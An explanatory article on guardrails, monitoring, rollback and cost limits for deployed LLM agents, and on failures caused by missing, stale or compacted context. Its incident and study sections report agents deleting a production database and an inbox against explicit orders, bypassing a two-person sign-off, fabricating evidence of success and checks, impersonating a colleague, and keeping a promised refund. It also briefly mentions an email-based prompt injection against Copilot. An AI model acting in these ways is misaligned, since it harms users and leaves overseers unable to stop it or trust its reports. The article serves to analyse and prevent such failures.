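# Guardrails, monitoring, rollback and cost limits for deployed LLM agents, and how poor context and memory make agents fail

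## What a deployed agent is made of and how its errors do damage

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. The model only produces text, so ordinary software around it carries out its choices, such as sending an email, changing a database or making a payment. In a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics, 60% said their organisations used agents for customer-facing tasks, and 21% said theirs let agents initiate financial transactions (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026).

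An agent with that reach can do harm even without an attacker. It may lose an instruction it received an hour earlier, or act on a false note from the week before. Engineers respond with controls that operate outside the model's reasoning. Guardrails are checks or limits that can block, change or delay an action. Monitoring means recording and watching what the agent does, rollback returns a system to an earlier state, and a budget caps what a run may spend. What each control can achieve depends on where it is placed in the agent.

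### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, an agent answers customer email for an online shop. It can read messages, look up orders, issue refunds and write notes. Its operator has given it a standing instruction (a rule that stays in force for the whole session) that refunds above $100 need a person's approval. A customer writes that a $140 coffee machine arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

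The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles the context, which is all the input the model receives at one step. Here the context contains the operator's instructions, tool descriptions and the customer's email. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In this case, the call is to look up the order. The harness runs the query against the shop's order system, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model should now ask for approval. If it proposes a $140 refund instead, the refund will go through unless something in the harness stops the call.

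Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the same cycle as planning, acting and observing. They say an agent "plans" if its output would count as planning had a person produced it, which doesn't imply human-like understanding. They use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold". The broader sense of "harness", meaning all the ordinary software around the model, suits a discussion of controls better because a control can be placed in any part of that software.

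A rule can be written in the model's context or enforced by code in the harness. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an expenses agent whose harness might include an instruction to flag anything over $100. That instruction is part of the context, and it works only if the model acts on it. Harness code that refuses any refund above $100 without a recorded approval may express the same policy, but it works whatever the model outputs.

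The model retains nothing between calls. Running it does not change its parameters, so at each step it has only what the harness supplies. Some providers store conversations on their own servers, but software there still has to give the model the old text again. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that requests from the company's customers arrive independently and that it has no reliable way to group them into sessions.

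The $100 rule can therefore affect the agent's fortieth step only if it is in the context at that step. On long runs, the harness has to shorten the context to fit the model's limit, and this compaction can drop the rule.

Persistent memory is information that the harness stores outside the context and brings back in later steps or sessions. When the refund agent notes that a customer prefers store credit, the note goes into a file or database and doesn't affect the model until it is fetched. The agent can therefore make a decision without a relevant fact that is stored in memory, or retrieve a false note weeks later with nothing to distinguish it from a true one.

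### From fault to failure

Engineers who build dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or event that can put a system into a wrong state, and that wrong state is called an error. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers differs from what it should be.

Suppose the shop's harness has a bug that leaves out the operator's instructions whenever an email thread grows very long. The bug is the fault, and it may have no effect for months. When a long thread arrives, the model receives a context without the $100 rule, which is an error. The error does no harm if the customer wants $30 back, but if the customer wants $140, the agent pays without approval, which is a failure. The fault can also lie in the model, which may overlook a rule that is in its context.

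An agent's errors tend to affect many later steps before they become visible. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a single mistaken assumption can shape later retrieval, planning and writing, and that randomness in the model and its tools makes the resulting failures hard to reproduce. If the refund agent matches an email to the wrong customer, it will look up the wrong order, write a courteous reply about it and save a note. Each step is sensible given the one before, and the saved note carries the error into the next session.

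Tracing a failure back to its fault is hard for the same reason. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic's engineering blog. Users of the company's research agent complained that it missed readily available information, and the team could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, a bad choice of sources or broken tools. The team found out only after it began recording traces, which are ordered logs of each run.

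### What an action changes, and where controls can act

The refund agent touches three kinds of state. Its own state consists of its context, its progress through the task and its stored notes. The operator's data are the order records and customer files in databases the shop controls. External effects are changes in systems the shop does not control, such as a payment that has reached the customer's bank or an email that has reached an inbox.

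The shop can restore the agent's state and the shop's own data if it saved copies, but it can't unsend an email. The agent's state, the data and the outside world can also become inconsistent with one another. If the harness returns the agent to a point just before the refund, the bank has still processed the payment, but the agent's context has no record of it, so the agent may well pay again.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. But nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share would be much higher for an agent that mainly answers email.

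Controls act at different points in the agent's loop. Before an action, permissions and policy rules determine which tool calls the harness will run, and a classifier model or a person at an approval gate can hold back an individual call. During an action, a sandbox limits what it can reach, and an idempotency key, a label on the request, lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and carry it out only once. After an action, a checkpoint (a saved copy) restores the agent's own state, backups and delayed deletion recover the operator's data, and compensation offsets an external effect with a new action, such as a charge that reverses a mistaken refund. Throughout the run, monitoring follows the trace, and a budget ends the run if it exceeds a limit on money, time or steps.

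### How companies run agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of agents in practice. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said that their agent executes at most ten before human intervention, including 47% who said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sandbox.

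Practitioners named reliability most often as a difficulty. Only 29 people answered, and 38% of them ranked "core technical performance", which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, as their top challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Reliability is hard to achieve partly because many mistakes are discovered late. A compiler and tests check a programming agent's work within minutes, but a mistake by an agent that handles insurance may show up only as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

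The teams coped mainly by limiting what their agents could access. Six gave their agents read-only access, and three kept theirs in a sandbox or simulation. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could bypass those restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

By these standards the refund agent is a fairly bold design. About half of the systems served a company's own employees, who can catch a mistake before it reaches anyone outside the company, and 40% served external customers. In the interviews, teams with external-facing agents said they used fixed sequences of actions and required approval at critical steps. Pan and colleagues found many of their respondents through their professional networks and set out to study successful deployments, so their figures probably describe careful teams in 2025 better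 than the average company.

Newer studies have measured run length and approval rather than steps, and their results are mixed. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it. Across its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls had a person involved in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. These estimates rely on Claude's classifications, which miss any review that Anthropic can't see.

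The limits look tighter inside ordinary companies. Of twelve companies in *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), seven used assistants for jobs such as writing and explaining code. Four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review, always with human review, tests or other checks before the output went further. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar division of labour at the utility Duke Energy, where agents coordinate simulations of the electrical grid and engineers make the decisions. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals, which found that the use of agents at work had risen sharply but most organisations still restricted the agents' autonomy.

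Some firms may be becoming less willing to let agents change live systems without human approval. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, compared two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for such changes rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups, so some of the rise may reflect who answered. Firms have reason for caution either way, since 61% of the August respondents whose organisations test before release had seen an agent or other language-model feature pass internal tests and then cause a customer-facing failure within the previous year.

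EY's figures suggest that controls have not kept up with the authority agents now hold. As EconoTimes reported, only 6% of the leaders said their organisation had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of its agents, and 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. In the past year, 99% had seen at least one problem or near miss that called for intervention. EY did not ask how serious these were, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how much damage agents cause.

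### What public incident records count

Evidence of actual damage comes from incident catalogues. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates from sources such as incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, merged the duplicates, and required a retrievable source and a supporting quotation for every record.

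The registry separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed that harm was possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live production database, and that counts as realized. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. Since nobody documented harm to a customer, the registry lists that event as demonstrated. The split follows closely from how each event came to light:

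| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

The row for failures with no adversary is relevant to the refund agent. In 82 of its 92 cases the system itself took the harmful action, but 44 of those involved no generative AI and were mostly failures of autonomous physical machines. That leaves 38 cases in which a generative system acted without an adversary prompting it, 34 of which caused actual harm. This is a small body of evidence, and tests built around attackers do not cover failures of this kind. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases, all of which depended on instructions planted by an attacker.

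These counts cannot be turned into failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, and companies seldom publicise a control that worked. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how the controls performed. There is also a commercial interest, since Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, hosts the registry's project page, and Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

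In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what the people involved could have done in 695 incidents from two older repositories. They sorted the incidents into twelve kinds of breakdown between person and agent. All twelve occurred both when a person took part in each of the agent's contributions and when the agent led the work, but more autonomy changed the form a breakdown took. The high-autonomy cases included harm to people who had never used the agent, and actions that nobody could reverse. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can see, stop and undo depends critically on how the operator configures the agent, and that the same model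 can fail differently on the same task under a different configuration.

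## How errors start when context is missing, wrong or unused

Suppose the refund agent pays $140 for a coffee machine that the shop has already refunded. This could have several causes. An employee may have made the first refund in a billing system that the agent can't query, so the refund never appeared in its context. The agent may have received an order record that was accurate in the morning but out of date by the afternoon. Or the record may have clearly shown the earlier refund, and the model proposed another one anyway.

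The shop loses the same amount each time, but the fixes differ. If a fact is missing, the agent needs to do another lookup or ask someone who knows. If a fact is stale or false, the agent needs to check the system that holds the current record. If the model has overlooked a fact already in its context, adding more text may only make that fact harder to find.

Many missing and stale facts come from ordinary business data. INFORMS's *Context is Key* (2026), an opinion piece by a data analyst, points out that the number 47392 may not refer to the same person in a company's sales, billing and contact records. Another example is an inventory system that updates only every four hours. An experienced clerk knows these details, but an agent has them only if someone has written them down where the harness can supply them. An agent can also lose facts when compaction drops them, or pick up false ones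 from its own saved notes. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for command-line work, describes a campaign in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed and the agents kept only a fragment of their history. They repeated work they had finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

### How errors add up over a run

A simple formula shows why a small error rate matters on a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and must get all n steps right, then

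success = pⁿ

At 99% per step, an agent completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate per step can take about 69 steps before its success rate falls to one half, while one that is 99.9% accurate can take about 693. An improvement that barely shows on a short test can therefore matter a great deal in a long run.

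The formula relies on two assumptions that don't hold for real agents: that every step is equally reliable, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

Errors can make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without an error less than half the time. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. The more of these answers were wrong, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of very large models that were almost perfect after an error-free history.

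The tendency to continue a pattern of mistakes disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading models now work this way, so the tendency may matter less than it did. But reasoning protects less against a false premise in the context, such as a wrong customer number.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. Successful runs tended to share a set of tool calls. A call outside that set made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to fall outside it too. Restarting the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest by the midpoint raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

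Agents can also recover from errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of programming agents and found that 71% of the successful ones had recovered from at least one error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how much repair can help. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60% survive.

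Curves fitted to real runs therefore need careful reading. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that the compounding formula fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, while the formula assumes it stays constant. The paper's projections are also unreliable, since it predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks from 61% accuracy per step, for which the formula gives about 2%.

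### How long an error stays hidden

The chance of repair depends partly on how soon an error becomes visible. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses on 89 command-line tasks, reusing published runs where they could. Of the 1,794 runs, 1,184 failed. A Claude model drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then read the run independently and settled every label. Their agreement was high, scoring between 0.78 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

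In every failed run, the annotators marked three points: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median decisive error came at step 7 of runs with a median length of 27 steps, and the first visible sign came at about step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, but a fifth of the failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

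In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of available information, 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% to obstacles in the environment. Available information includes facts the agent could have looked up as well as facts already in its context. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption, which often means the agent guessed when it was missing a fact. Another 14.9% of errors came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement.

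Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. The agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Some of that gap may come from the tasks, since easier tasks may also produce clearer error messages. Once recovery was impossible, 82% of the failed runs continued without real progress. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, so a refund agent's confident closing email is poor proof that the customer received the money.

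### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of neglect in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They took 88 of the runs from Who&When, a public collection in which agents mostly search the web to answer questions, and seven from a second, mixed collection. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form. It identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, the step at which the failure appeared, any earlier message or observation that contradicted the error, and what the agents did with that evidence. For every step it named, it had to cite the place in the run so that a reader could check it.

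In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from fault to symptom was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact it had never obtained or claimed a check it had never run, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped.

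In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the run before the failure. In 60 of those (88%), the agents did not act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but no response completely removed the false belief or other faulty state. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

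Some failures began in the harness. In 26 of 58 Who&When runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these runs, the harness then submitted an answer that no agent had produced. Who&When's human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of them.

The annotator also judged which controls could have detected each error and reached the part of the system that contained it. Several controls could qualify for one run, and the annotator marked one as the most direct.

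| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule that stops or escalates a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for each stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
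| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Policy rules on individual actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination rules between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Keeping untrusted data from steering actions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Checkpoints probably score so low because a saved copy doesn't detect faults by itself. In a separate judgment, restoring the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the restored agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule.

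The table contains judgments about what might have worked, because nobody reran the agents with any of these controls in place. A model made those judgments knowing that every run had failed, and no people repeated the annotation to measure agreement. The model rated its confidence as high for only 38 records. As a partial check, the step where the model placed the error's origin can be compared with the decisive mistake that the collection's human annotators had marked in each Who&When run. The two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 cases. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in sandboxes, so they provide no evidence about recovering a payment or an email. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and still succeed.

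The 74% figure for an independent judge is the most doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues got much lower results in a similar test. They gave a Claude model the opening steps of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asked whether each run was already beyond recovery. The model caught 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when it was told only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was given the task's requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable. The tasks and the question differed from those in the 95-run study, but the gap suggests that contradictions are much easier to find in hindsight.

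### What longer context windows have improved

When models failed to use evidence they had been given, researchers first attributed the failure to the length of the input. Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2024) that models could overlook relevant information in the middle of a long prompt. The first Vending-Bench followed a year later and had agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had runs that went off course after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop. Wang and colleagues point out that these breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so length was at most part of the cause.

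Models have since become much better at finding text in a long input. In one demanding test, the model must reproduce a particular one of eight similar items planted in a long conversation. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.3% for the new model in that range, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer and writer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a lasting problem with long contexts (Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*).

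Finding a passage on request is easier than applying a rule that nobody has mentioned. A customer's email doesn't mention the $100 limit, so the model has to connect the two itself. Other recent models still struggle with much shorter inputs. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 and found that both lost accuracy as the input grew. On a task with inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, both made the least use of evidence near the middle of the input.

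A larger context window can even make an agent perform worse. *No Reset* (November 2026) gave agents a sequence of tasks and let the history accumulate. Extending the window from 200,000 to a million tokens lowered accuracy on a sequence of programming tasks for every frontier model tested. The models also produced 20–60% less output than when they started each task afresh. On a second benchmark, the drop began with the second task, long before the context was full. Agents saved small programs for later tasks, and any shortcuts in those programs carried over. *CORVUS* (2026), which reviews earlier research on programming agents, concludes that duplicate or stale material can reduce a model's effectiveness even when everything fits in the window. A shop that handles all its customers in one long session takes the same risk, and can avoid much of it by starting each case with a fresh context.

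Scores on the successor to the vending test reflect pricing, negotiation and conduct as well as memory. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs, and that the test's creators think a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. By August, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182, but Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes that test as a competition between models, so the results may not be directly comparable. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives an example of how conduct can affect the balance. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired snack bar and then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar mattered.

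### Fetching facts when a decision needs them

An operator can keep the context short and have the harness fetch each fact when a decision depends on it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested this with three small open models. When the evidence sat inside a long context, all three used it less as the context grew. When the researchers supplied only the retrieved evidence, two of the models made nearly full use of it at every length. But fetching a fact doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. For the third model, Gemma3-12B, retrieval missed the evidence in only 21 of 3,200 examples, but the model failed to integrate it in 802.

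The agent may also fail to identify a fact it needs. Whenever the model proposes a refund, the harness can automatically fetch the order, its refund history and the refund policy, then call the model again with only that material and the customer's request, so the lookup doesn't depend on the model. If no system holds the missing fact, someone has to ask for it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when an answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions.

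### Fixing the task at the start

A task contract records, before work begins, what the agent must achieve, what it must leave alone, what authority and resources it has, and what evidence will show that the task is complete. The agent can revise its plan as it learns more, but not the contract. For the coffee machine, the contract might name the order, allow one refund, and require a person's approval for a refund above $100. It might also forbid changes to the customer's account and specify that only the payment service's confirmation counts as proof that the refund went through.

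Wang and colleagues describe a case where such limits would have helped. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the address of a code repository. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex to reply. A contract that let the agent read the staff directory but not change it would have prevented the renaming if the harness had enforced the contract. A limit on repeated waiting would have ended the run much sooner.

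Some evidence supports writing requirements down where a checker can read them. In the monitoring test by Zhao and colleagues, adding the task's requirements raised detection of ignored requirements from 3% to 22%, which still left most of them undetected.

A contract also preserves any mistake made while writing it. In 13 of the 95 failed runs, the error began when the system first took on the task, mostly because a managing agent gave the other agents a garbled question or a different one. The harness should keep the original request with the contract so that a checker can compare them.

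### Re-checking beliefs before acting

A re-check compares the agent's information with the records in the source system just before an action that depends on it. When the refund agent proposes a payment, the harness pauses the call and looks up the order directly. If the customer, the amount paid or any earlier refund conflicts with the details in the call, the harness refuses the payment and gives the model the fresh record. In the website example, one command to print the current folder would have exposed the error at step 3. The agent looking for Alex Turner only had to compare the name in its message with the recipient's name.

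The comparison has to use a new observation, because asking the model whether it is sure only makes it reuse the context that misled it. Wang and colleagues cite LongHorizon-Harness, a system that stores the state of the task outside the context and updates it with facts verified in the environment. Its developers reported gains on a benchmark for command-line work and another for desktop use.

In 28% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that came too late to change the outcome. Checking every step would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to check just before the agent takes an action that is hard to reverse or adopts a belief that many later steps will depend on.

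A re-check can't catch a fact that no system records, or one that reaches the database hours late. The facts can also change between the check and the action, as when a member of staff refunds the coffee machine a second after the agent's lookup. To prevent this kind of error, the harness can send the version number of the record it checked with the payment request, so that the payment service can refuse the request if the record has since changed. This works only if the service supports such conditional requests and every refund, including those made by staff, updates the same record.

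## How shortening the context drops instructions

A re-check can recover an order record from the shop's database, but a standing instruction typed during the session may exist only in the context. If it is dropped from there, the harness can't recover it. Suppose a supervisor asks the refund agent to draft replies to a batch of complaints and send nothing until she has read the drafts. The agent works through two hundred emails, the context fills up, and the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. If the summary lists the finished drafts but leaves out her instruction to wait, the agent may treat sending them as the next step.

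### One compaction, step by step

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a typical form of compaction. After each model response, the developer's software counts the tokens in use. If the count exceeds a threshold, 100,000 by default, the software inserts a message asking the model to summarize the work so far. It then replaces the message history with the summary, and the model continues from there. In Anthropic's example, this shrinks a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand.

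The threshold that triggers compaction varies. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, while UK AISI's *Compaction* gives 90% of the context window for Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. Some developers compact long before the window is full because long inputs cost more and can make the model less accurate.

The original conversation often remains in storage, but agents rarely go back to it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if Claude Fable 5 wrote a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history for every request, each summary would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes. Agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI therefore keep the old summary, and the next compaction summarizes it along with whatever has happened since. A rule omitted from one summary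 will be missing from later ones unless someone repeats it or the agent comes across it again in a file.

The usual way to shorten the context is self-summarization, in which the working model writes the summary itself. A harness can also clear old tool results, or save the full history to a file before it summarizes.

| Method | What leaves the context | What happens to a rule in an early user message |
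|---|---|---|
| Self-summarization | The whole history | It survives only if the summary repeats it |
| Clearing old tool results | The output of older tool calls | It stays |
| Summary plus a saved file | The whole history, with a copy on disk | It is in the file, if the agent looks |

Anthropic's version of clearing replaces tool results with short placeholders, oldest first, and by default keeps the three most recent. It doesn't change users' messages. But a refund policy that the agent read through a tool is a tool result, so it can be cleared unless the developer exempts that tool.

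*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods in one programming agent, OpenCode, and found that none beat plain self-summarization on task scores. The researchers combined clearing with summaries because clearing alone can't shorten a conversation indefinitely. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, saving the history to a file made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. A saved file also protects rules poorly, because an agent that has lost a rule has little reason to look for it.

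### Why the task survives better than the rules

Summary prompts focus on finishing the work. Anthropic's default prompt covers the task, its current state, discoveries, next steps and other context worth preserving. It also mentions constraints and user preferences, as does the prompt that Salle and colleagues used, but models still leave rules out. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps whatever it needs to continue the task. The refund agent needs the list of unanswered emails to continue, but it can answer them all without knowing the supervisor's condition. This explanation is a hypothesis, though it fits the pattern of what gets lost.

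The model also has to write the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need later. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a communication problem in which one party sees the whole history and sends a message of limited length, and a second party must answer a later question from that message alone. They prove that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that solves the communication problem. Known limits on such messages therefore apply to any summarizer, however good the model.

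Some information can't be compressed into a short summary. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, told it that it would later be asked whether given addresses were on the list, and had Anthropic's service compact the conversation. Afterwards the model answered 50.5% to 55.5% of questions wrong, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when the full list was in context. The summaries held less than one bit per address, so even an ideal method would have answered about a quarter of the questions wrong.

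A standing instruction, by contrast, takes up only a sentence or two. A model that leaves it out of a summary of several hundred tokens could easily have kept it.

### The deleted inbox

The best-known case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about it from 23 February 2026. She had asked the agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting. A screenshot of the chat shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while the agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed its processes.

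Yue said the routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this as her own account of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but had not worked out whether she had missed one. If she had, that instruction could also have contributed.

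*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction could produce the same behaviour. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had an inbox of 460 emails with tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

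The agent deleted no email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them. When the scripted user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13. In some of those 13 sessions, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval, or asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step.

The summary still contained the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted email in only two of those. It deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule. These figures are rough, because the 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five phrasings of "keep going", and all used one model. Still, the experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible.

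### How often a rule survives

The same researchers then ran a much larger test. They wrote 15 rules, such as a ban on sending email on the user's behalf, and inserted them one at a time into long chats, tool-using runs and research runs. Most of these histories were about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the rule. Its verdicts matched a person's labels on all 50 summaries checked.

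On average, 17% of the rules survived. This average covers very different methods, including two that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept 98% of the rules in research runs but 6.7% in chats with the same prompt. The average therefore doesn't predict how many rules a particular product would keep. But losses also appeared when Wang and colleagues tested 126 real rules that programmers had written in GitHub issues. No method in that test kept more than 28.6% of them.

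A summary may contain a rule that the model then ignores, so the researchers also measured behaviour. After compaction they asked the model a question with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the rule. A model that has never seen the rule will often pick the obedient answer by luck, and the measure they call effective retention corrects for this:

effective retention = (C − N) / (U − N)

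C is the share of obedient answers after compaction. N is the share when the model has the full history but the rule was never in it. U is the share when the rule appears directly after the summary, which is the best the model can do. With gpt-oss-120b as the summarizer and Anthropic's prompt, the tool-using runs gave C = 58.5%, N = 46.1% and U = 98.3%:

(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 = 23.8%

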